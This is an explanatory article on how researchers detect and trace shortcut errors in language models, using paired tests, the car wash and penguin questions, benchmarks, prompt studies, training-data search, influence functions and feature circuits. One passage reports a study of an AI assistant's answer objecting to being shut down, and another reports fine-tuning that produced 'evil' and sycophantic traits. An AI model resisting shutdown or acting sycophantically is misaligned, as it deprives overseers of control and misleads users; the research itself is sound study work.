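If a model picks ice for both species, replacing "African" with "emperor" did not change its choice. A missing fact or a preference for option A would produce the same result, so this alone doesn't prove that the word "penguins" caused the error. If the model's answers vary between attempts, the tester also has to repeat each version several times.

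To test whether the common name causes the wrong answer, the tester could replace "African penguins" with *Spheniscus demersus*, the scientific name of the same bird. If the model places *Spheniscus demersus* on beaches but African penguins on ice, the common name very probably caused the error, since the correct answer is the same for both. If the model answers ice both times, it may not recognise the scientific name, or it may associate that name with ice too.

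A model can pass a pair and still be using a shortcut. In the invented corpus used earlier, "African penguin" appeared much more often with "beach" than with "ice", so a model could pass by associating each full species name with a place, without learning anything about breeding. Gardner and colleagues accept this limit for contrast sets in general. A failure can show that a model has not learned a distinction, but success cannot confirm that it has, because no one can write every possible variant.

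### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance is a cue that favours walking, but the person should drive because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up, the company Opper AI found that only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

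Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the right answer is hard to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. To distinguish the two, a tester can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed, so a model that had worked out why the car mattered would now recommend walking, while a model that treats driving as the safe answer would still recommend driving.

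Li and colleagues call an unstated requirement of this kind a constraint. If $C$ is the option that the constraint requires, here driving, they define selectivity as

$$S = P(C \mid \text{constraint present}) - P(C \mid \text{constraint removed}).$$

A model that always answers "drive" has $S = 1 - 1 = 0$, although it gets the original question right every time. A model that always answers "walk" also has $S = 0 - 0 = 0$. A model that answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has $S = 1 - 0 = 1$.

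Selectivity doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A model that chooses driving 90% of the time with the constraint and 30% without it has a selectivity of 0.6. So does a model that chooses driving 60% of the time with the constraint and never without it. The first model's mistakes are mostly driving when it could walk, while the second's are all walking when it needs the car. A tester should therefore report both probabilities as well as $S$.

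### How the answer changes with distance

With open models, researchers can measure the preference for walking directly. Li and colleagues gave seven open models the car wash question with 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. After each question they added "Final:" and computed

$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where walking is sensible at short distances.

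| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | First tested distance at which the model drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In every row, the need to bring the car lowers the preference for walking, but in six of the seven, walking is still preferred. For Qwen3.5-27B at 10 metres, it lowers the score by 3.7 to 2.4, which still makes "walk" about 11 times as probable as "drive" ($e^{2.4} \approx 11$). This looks very much like the additive competition between "ice" and "beach", in which the deciding fact can count against the associated option without stopping the model from choosing it.

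As the distance grew, the car wash scores fell much as the coffee scores did, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts a model's preference by a roughly constant amount instead of settling the answer. But the correlation can't show that the shift is constant, because two curves can correlate perfectly even when one is twice as steep as the other. For Qwen3-8B, the shift was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances.

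They also argue that GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right only because it has little preference for walking in the first place. They expect that if the constraint determined the answer, the score would not change with distance. That seems too strict, because a person who knows that the car must come along could still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. But their wider tests support their doubts about this model. It got only 31.7% right when it wrote out its answers to a larger set of questions that required something to be at the destination.

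The scores in the table come from a single word that each model predicts without writing any reasoning first. They show which answer a model initially leans towards, but it may reach a different one if it reasons before answering.

### Hiding the cue

Researchers can also test which words affect an answer by occlusion, which means hiding part of the question and measuring how much the score changes. If hiding the distance changes the score much more than hiding the purpose of the trip, the distance probably has more influence. However, the hidden words have to be replaced with something, and the replacement may also affect the score.

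Li and colleagues replaced the distance or the purpose with a blank, a vaguer phrase such as "not far from my home", or a phrase with the opposite implication. In the last case, a short distance became 100 kilometres, and washing the car became buying a coffee. They divided the average effect of replacing the distance by the average effect of replacing the purpose. A ratio above 1 means the distance had the larger effect.

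| Model | Blank | Vaguer phrase | Opposite implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.1 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the distance mattered about four times as much as the purpose with two of the replacements, but only half as much with the vaguer "not far from my home". The replacements aren't equally strong for the two parts of the question. "Not far from my home" still suggests a short walk, so it removes little of the cue, while 100 kilometres is a strong reason to drive. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ratios only as a rough guide.

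The nesting question would have the same problem. Replacing "African" with a blank leaves a question about penguins in general, and replacing it with "emperor" gives a question with a different right answer. Neither replacement measures the influence of "African" alone. A paired test also replaces words, but the tester knows the correct answer to each version and can check whether the model gives it.

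### Which constraints models miss

To see how common the car wash error is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices. Its main part has 142 scenarios in which a constraint from one of five families applies. A presence constraint requires something, such as the car, to be at the destination. In the other four families, the chosen means can't do the job, a precondition fails, the place doesn't offer the service, or a step or opening time rules out the plan.

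Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. They averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 82% and 93% on the other four constraint families. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. In 19 scenarios that tested the same cue at three strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

HOB also contains 141 versions with the constraint removed, but most of them also changed too many other details. In the car wash scenario, for example, the gift card version adds a friend's birthday and leaves out a road trip. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, only four met their later standard for a minimal change. A difference in accuracy between the two versions could therefore come from the wording.

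### Constraints applied where they don't belong

CORE-100, the same team's second benchmark, uses much closer pairs. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions that differ in length by at most two words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry.

The researchers chose the scenarios from 141 candidates with the help of 22 trained raters. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of a scenario in the same round. A scenario could enter the benchmark only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized the scenarios before running any model on them.

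They then gave each version to each of ten models seven times, as a choice between two lettered options, and varied which letter marked the right answer. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose the option the constraint requires. The models appear in order of their score with the constraint present, the score an ordinary benchmark would report.

| Model | Constraint present | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
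|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 0.816 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 0.826 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 0.843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 0.637 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 0.410 |
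| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 0.867 |

Every model applied an absent constraint more often than it missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth on selectivity because it chose the more cautious option in 18.4% of the answers where nothing required it. On that measure, DeepSeek R1 moves up from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters. The raters' figure is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

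Selectivity weights these two kinds of error equally, but they aren't equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. Driving there for a gift card still works, although the raters preferred walking in such cases. Claude Opus 4.6 could reasonably still rank first for a user who mainly wants plans that work.

Models again did worst on presence constraints. On average, the ten models respected them in 72.9% of answers, compared with 92% to 100% for the other families of constraints. GPT-5.4 chose the right option in only 47% of its answers to these questions, and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 presence scenarios, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 96%, so Li and colleagues' statement that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of only some of them. Some models may have seen the original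 question in training, since it was widely shared.

A third version of each scenario states the constraint, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. A fourth adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the colour of the couch's cover. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points. The irrelevant clause changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the content of the added words. These models could evidently act on the constraint when it was stated.

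The pairs also showed a problem with using a language model as the grader. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a description of the constraint and had it grade answers to versions of the question without that constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 sampled answers correctly.

### Whether better prompts fix the error

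Several studies report that changing the prompt largely corrects errors like the car wash one. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no special instructions, the model wrongly recommended walking every time. Telling it to work through the situation, task, action and result (the STAR method) raised its score to 85%. Telling it which car the user owned and that the car was parked in the driveway, without STAR, raised its score only to 30%.

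Jo suggests that STAR works because the model has to write down its goal before it answers. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it wrote about getting the person there. This fits the explanation, but a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also describe the task in terms of the car. With only 20 attempts, a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%.

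In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly every time with the short STAR prompt. But when the same STAR instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from a commercial interview-coaching program, it answered correctly 0% of the time with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt encouraged the model to give its main point first. In one case the model answered "Walk" and then explained correctly that the car had to be there. All three conditions included STAR, so the comparison doesn't show how much STAR itself helped the newer model.

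Wu and colleagues tested three instructions on all of SaliTrap with two models, and each instruction helped both models. Asking the model to first check whether the task was feasible helped most. Requiring it to state whether the task was feasible helped least, perhaps because a model can write this statement without using it to reach its answer.

None of these three studies included versions without the constraint, so an instruction that simply made a model more inclined to drive, or to call a plan impossible, would have produced the same gains. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving four models three instructions on both versions of every CORE-100 scenario. The instructions were to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, and break the goal into steps. In the last column of the table, a positive number means more errors.

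| Study | Models | Change when the constraint applies | Change when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, first study | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | from 0% to 85% with STAR | not tested |
| Jo, follow-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | from 100% to 0% or 30% in a long prompt | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | two models | improvement with all three instructions | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | four models | −5.4 to +3.3 points | −2.7 to +4.9 points |

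Li and colleagues specified these 12 comparisons in advance. With so many comparisons, one could easily look successful by chance, so they required stronger evidence from each. Only one met that standard, and in it, breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

Nearly all the constraints GPT-5.4 missed were presence constraints, and missing them lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Each of the three instructions recovered only 0.4 of a point. A further instruction, to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 wrongly apply absent constraints 31 points more often.

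The format of the test may explain some of the disagreement. CORE-100 required the answer on the first line of the response, so a model that didn't reason privately beforehand had to choose before it could list any conditions. Jo's follow-up suggests that answering first can cancel the benefit of an instruction. On HOB, where models answered freely, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. The gain appeared both with and without the constraint, so a general shift towards caution doesn't explain it.

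Results for the same instruction on HOB show that a combined score can be misleading. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on prompts where the constraint applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole improvement came from other prompts, mostly those with the constraint removed. So there is good evidence that some instructions help some models with the car wash question, but little evidence so far that they make models better at telling when a constraint applies.

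### Testing many shortcuts at once

Earlier researchers tested for shortcuts with lists of known cues. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents *Shortcut Suite*, a collection of tests that covers six cues. In each item, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One cue is a run of words that appears in both sentences. For example, "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" contains the words "the professor recommended the bankers", but it doesn't mean that the professor recommended anyone.

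For the shared-word cues, the collection has equal numbers of sentences that follow and sentences that don't, which exposes a model that always gives the same answer. Given a few examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B scored 100% on the sentences that followed and 0% on the others. It had answered "follows" every time, so its selectivity was 0, the same as for the model that always answers "drive".

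Other items add a cue without changing the right answer. When the researchers added statements such as "and green is not red", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They report that step-by-step reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts, but its effect on GPT-4 varied. On items where one sentence didn't follow from the other, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3% for one shared-word cue and raised it from 80.0% to 94.0% for another. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful for its method.

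A list like this can only test cues that someone has already thought of. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava, in *UNMASK*, described a way to find new ones automatically. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on labelled texts. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern goes with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
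3. The program checks whether the model under test gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a different language model checks the result. If the probability of the label then falls by enough, the model under test was relying on the pattern.

These edits are the reverse of a paired test, which keeps the cue and changes the correct answer. The last step matters because a pattern in the data may not affect a model. On the same kind of sentence pairs, UNMASK confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with contradiction in the data, but neither model relied on it.

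In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the correct label. But the edits can change other things about a text, and GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of a single pattern may be too large. For film reviews, the method found that BERT relied on none of the sentiment words tested. This result may reflect the edits more than BERT's behavior, because a rewritten review has to express the same opinion and will usually contain other words that convey it.

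UNMASK can't find a cue that depends on meaning or style and has no simple test in code. A line of code could check for "penguin" in a question and "ice" in an option. But Ravuru and Srivastava tested models that sort texts into fixed categories. Multiple-choice options change with each question, so the method would need a different way to define which answer a cue favours.

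## Tracing an error to the training text and to parts of the model

A paired test can show that the word "penguins" leads a model to answer "sea ice", but it can't show which training passages caused the error or which parts of the network produce it. Finding those requires the training text, the model's internal numbers, or both. Most companies publish neither for their best models, so researchers either study open models or need access to a company's own.

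### Searching the training text

The simplest method is to count how often the cue and the option appear together in the training text and then read the passages. Scanning trillions of words for every search would take far too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, sort the text in advance. Their index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the invented text "penguins like ice penguins like fish", the list is:

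| Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|
| 6 | fish |
| 3 | ice penguins like fish |
| 5 | like fish |
| 2 | like ice penguins like fish |
| 4 | penguins like fish |
| 1 | penguins like ice penguins like fish |

All occurrences of "penguins like" are next to each other in the sorted list, so a program only has to find the first and last of them and count the rows. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 43 halvings for a list of 5 trillion positions. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

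It can also retrieve documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as "sea ice" with either "African penguin" or "African penguins". The indexed collections include the Pile, where Kang and Choi counted subjects and answers.

These searches can easily count the wrong things. Documents in the indexed collections average 857 tokens, but some have as many as 20 million, so two words in the same document may be unrelated. The search also matches only spelling, so a search for "penguins" and "ice" would return reports about the Pittsburgh Penguins, an ice hockey team, and a search for "African penguin" would miss passages that call the bird a jackass penguin.

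OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the open OLMo models, whose training text contains about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also appear word for word in the training text, without continuing past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, keeps 23 runs.
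3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

Tracing a typical answer to the training text takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system found nearly the whole sentence in the training text, and a user could open the source to check the claim. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked documents' relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

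A multiple-choice answer gives OLMoTrace very little text to match. "Sea ice" appears in a huge number of documents, and the system would show a random ten of them. A user could trace the model's explanation of its choice instead, but that explanation may not describe what led to the choice.

Rewording also breaks the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how near the top each method ranked the true source. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A paraphrased sentence about penguins would cause the same problem.

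### Why a high count is only a lead

If a search finds hundreds of passages that mention penguins and ice, the model had many chances to learn the association. It may still have answered "sea ice" for another reason, such as a preference for option A. The correct option may also appear in many passages that mention penguins. Kang and Choi's evidence was stronger because they compared passage counts with answers across many facts.

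Matching text also explains some kinds of prediction much better than others. Liu, Min and colleagues wrote a program that finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the Pile and predicts whatever followed it there. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens in human writing, compared with 29% when it was limited to five-token runs. It was good at completing common phrases such as "born in", but not at recalling facts. A match is therefore probably better evidence of where a model got its wording than of where it got a fact.

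The developers of OLMoTrace warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causing or supporting the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, makes a stronger claim, describing the system as a way to identify memorised content. A match shows that the model could have memorised the words, but a model can also produce a common phrase without copying it from any particular document. Finding out whether a passage affected the answer would require training the model without it.

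### Estimating the effect of one passage

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every training passage. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate each passage's effect on a model's answer without retraining. They take a trained model, a question with an answer, and a set of training passages, and give each passage a score.

The estimate combines three quantities. One is the direction in which training on the passage pushes the model's parameters. Another is how strongly the rest of the training text resists a move in that direction. The last is how much the resulting move changes the probability of the answer. As a formula, the influence of passage $z$ is

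$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability and $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the passage. The symbol $\nabla$ means the slope with respect to the parameters. $H$, called the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average training loss curves. With $N$ passages in the training text, adding another copy of $z$ changes $f$ by about $I(z)/N$, and removing one changes it by about $-I(z)/N$.

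An invented model with a single parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose that raising the parameter by a small amount raises $f$ at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the passage at a rate of 3, and that the curvature is 4. The influence is then

$$-2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-3) = 1.5.$$

With 1,000 training passages, adding another copy would raise $f$ by 0.0015, which makes the answer about 0.15% more probable than before.

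For the nesting question, a better choice of $f$ is the difference between the two options' log-probabilities, $\log P(\text{sea ice}) - \log P(\text{sandy beaches})$. A passage about bird colonies in general might raise both probabilities without making "sea ice" more likely relative to "sandy beaches". It would still score high if $f$ measured only the probability of "sea ice".

The Hessian is the main obstacle for large models, because a model with 52 billion parameters would have a Hessian with about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible at this size with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of the table for each layer. It then approximates each block with two much smaller tables, one for the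 layer's inputs and one for the slopes at its outputs, and a list of corrected strengths. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, but EK-FAC stores about 3 million numbers.

The calculation also needs the slope of the loss for every training passage, which takes as much computation as training the model. One way to save time is to consider only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer. This would be a poor choice for studying word associations, because it guarantees that the results share words with the question. The other way, which Grosse and colleagues also used, is to compress the slopes for dozens of questions and compare them all with an unfiltered sample of the training text in one pass.

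"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compared models of different sizes on an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, all 20 of the most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a crew prepares to leave its computer behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Larger models showed more abstract patterns of influence in other tests too.

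Even so, passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A passage that mentions penguins before ice could therefore contribute to the error, while one that mentions ice first should contribute almost nothing. Ordinary co-occurrence counts are the same for both passages.

### Facts and reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same approximation to compare factual questions with simple mathematics problems. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million passages from the text used to train both. They gave each model 40 questions of each kind, then looked for each answer among the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01%.

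For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure.

The sample contained many of the answers to individual steps in the mathematics problems, but the passages with those answers weren't among the most influential. The influential passages were more likely to show a method, such as code that calculates the slope of a line. A passage that influenced one slope problem usually influenced the others as well.

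The nesting question asks for a fact, so there is a reasonable chance of tracing a model's answer to particular passages in the training text. This would probably be harder for the car wash question, which requires some reasoning, but that is a guess, because the only reasoning Ruis and colleagues tested was mathematical.

They also sampled only a small part of the training text, and they acknowledge that the models could have retrieved the mathematical answers from rare passages outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the pattern didn't appear for control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning.

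### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

An influence score for a single answer can depend on incidental words in it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a concept. The quantity in the formula becomes

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x, \theta),$$

where $a(x,\theta)$ is the model's internal vector for the text $x$ at one layer, and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept. The method then estimates which training examples make the model activate that concept.

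The researchers tested this on two undesirable traits, "evil" and sycophancy, which can appear after a model trains on narrow data such as bad medical advice. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that were half harmful and half harmless. Then they ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores and trained again. This reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Because the researchers retrained the models, the results are good causal evidence about the effect of groups of examples, though only in fine-tuning.

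They also grouped the training examples by topic when tracing one answer that encouraged violent revenge. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead picked out groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which are closer to the trait.

A faster version measures only how strongly each example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in one dataset of mathematical mistakes, but it gave the best result on a real collection of chat conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples that the faster version ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full collection, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

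For the nesting question, the concept might be "polar surroundings". A tester could look for training passages that make a model activate this concept when someone mentions African penguins. But the tester has to choose the concept in advance, and a wrong guess about the cause could still produce a plausible list of passages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with named concepts built in from the start. Its method for tracing answers to training data looks for data that resembles the output, so the results would still only suggest possible causes.

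### When influence estimates mislead

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found influence functions often match the results of retraining poorly. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but developers stop training large models before that point, and many settings may do equally well. In practice, the formula estimates how the parameters would move if the passage received more weight while a penalty kept the model close to its present state. It could therefore miss cases where the model needed certain passages to develop some internal mechanism. The researchers checked their approximation against this smaller change, not against full retraining.

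Ruis and colleagues checked the method on a smaller scale by retraining. When they removed the most influential fine-tuning examples and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

Both teams counted only influence that passes through feed-forward layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out attention in a very small model. The quality score of the estimates fell from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this as a minor loss and reports that attention contributed 14.5% of the total influence. But 14.5% is the relative drop in the quality score, not a share of influence. Attention could matter more for a question where the model has to connect "African" with "penguins".

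Some high influence scores also seem to reflect little more than shared words. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which simple word matching traced facts to training text at least as well as influence methods did. They also cite a 2024 study in which large influence scores came with negligible changes in a model's behavior.

A list of passages that merely repeat the words of the question is usually a sign that the method has failed. This is harder to judge with a spurious association. If a model learned to answer "ice" from passages about penguins on ice, the influential passages should contain those words, but a method that only matches words would produce the same list. Using the difference between the two options as $f$ helps distinguish the two cases. Passages about African penguins on beaches share just as many words with the question, but they should have negative scores because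 they make "sea ice" less likely relative to "sandy beaches".

An error may also come from many training passages rather than a few. *LMD3* (2024) points out that research of this kind usually assumes that a small set of training examples is responsible for a given behaviour, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages. If 10,000 passages each strengthen the link between penguins and ice a little, reading the top ten reveals little about the rest, and removing them would change almost nothing. The top-ranked passages can also be noise. For one of Ruis and colleagues' mathematics problems, the passage ranked most influential had nothing to do with the question.

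### Finding the features behind an answer

Researchers can also look for the parts of a network that produce an answer, without using its training text. Single neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's vector, are usually hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use sparse autoencoders to separate these things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a vector $x$ as

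$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is in the current text. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. The researchers used Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers each, and autoencoders with 32,768 features each. People interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In an invented example, the vector at "penguins" might be mostly 2.0 times a "birds" feature plus 1.5 times a "snow and ice" feature.

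To find out which features affect an answer, the researchers compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a measure $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They could then replace a feature's activity $a$ in the first prompt with its activity $a'$ in the second and record the change in $m$. Since this would take too long for every feature, they estimate the change from the slope of $m$:

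$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form a feature circuit. On tests of subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 components explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison somewhat favors the feature circuits, because they also include the $\varepsilon$ terms, each of which holds everything its autoencoder missed.

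Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to remove a spurious cue. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers read example texts for each of the 67 features in its circuit and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women.

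They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% means the output was unrelated to gender. The last column shows accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
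| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After it was retrained on the original biased set, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose them by hand, so they used the balanced data to pick the 55 that contributed most to detecting gender. Even with that advantage, removing these neurons worked much less well.

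The improvement is strong causal evidence that the classifier had relied on those features. But Pythia-70M is a very small model, the task had only two answers, and gender was never needed to give the right one. In the nesting question, by contrast, switching off a "snow and ice" feature might correct the answer for African penguins but make the answer for emperor penguins wrong.

The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, which could hide an association. Reading 67 features by hand is practical, but a larger model's circuit might have thousands. More recently, Kowal and colleagues used autoencoder features to sort training examples into the topic groups described above, though they don't claim this is the best way to group them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the case against neurons. If small sets of neurons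 are enough, researchers may not need to train autoencoders to find a circuit, but they would still have to work out what the neurons represent.

### A hypothetical trace of the penguin error

Suppose an OLMo model chooses sea ice for African penguins regardless of the order of the options, but gives the correct breeding location when asked for it separately. Its training text is public, so a researcher could apply all three methods. The procedure and results below are hypothetical.

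1. Count the passages that mention African penguins near "sea ice" and near "beach", and do the same for penguins in general. Read a sample to remove the hockey reports. Then repeat the counts and the question for many other animals with a well-known relative, such as desert foxes, to see whether wrong answers become more common as the misleading counts rise.
2. Compute influence scores for the difference between "sea ice" and "sandy beaches", using an unfiltered sample of the training text as well as the passages from the search. For comparison, include passages about penguins that mention neither place and passages about ice that don't mention penguins.
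3. Train sparse autoencoders on the model, or use existing ones, and find the features with the largest effect on the same difference. Switch off the ones that seem to represent ice or polar surroundings, and ask the question again. As a control, switch off equally active features with other meanings.

The earlier invented example, in which "ice" and "beach" had total scores of 3.0 and 2.5, can illustrate the last step. If a "snow and ice" feature supplied 1.5 of the score for "ice", switching it off would lower that score to 1.5 and raise the probability of "beach" from 38% to about 73%. The researcher would then have to ask the model about emperor penguins too. If the model now put them on beaches, the edit would have replaced one error with another, but it would still show that the feature affected both answers.

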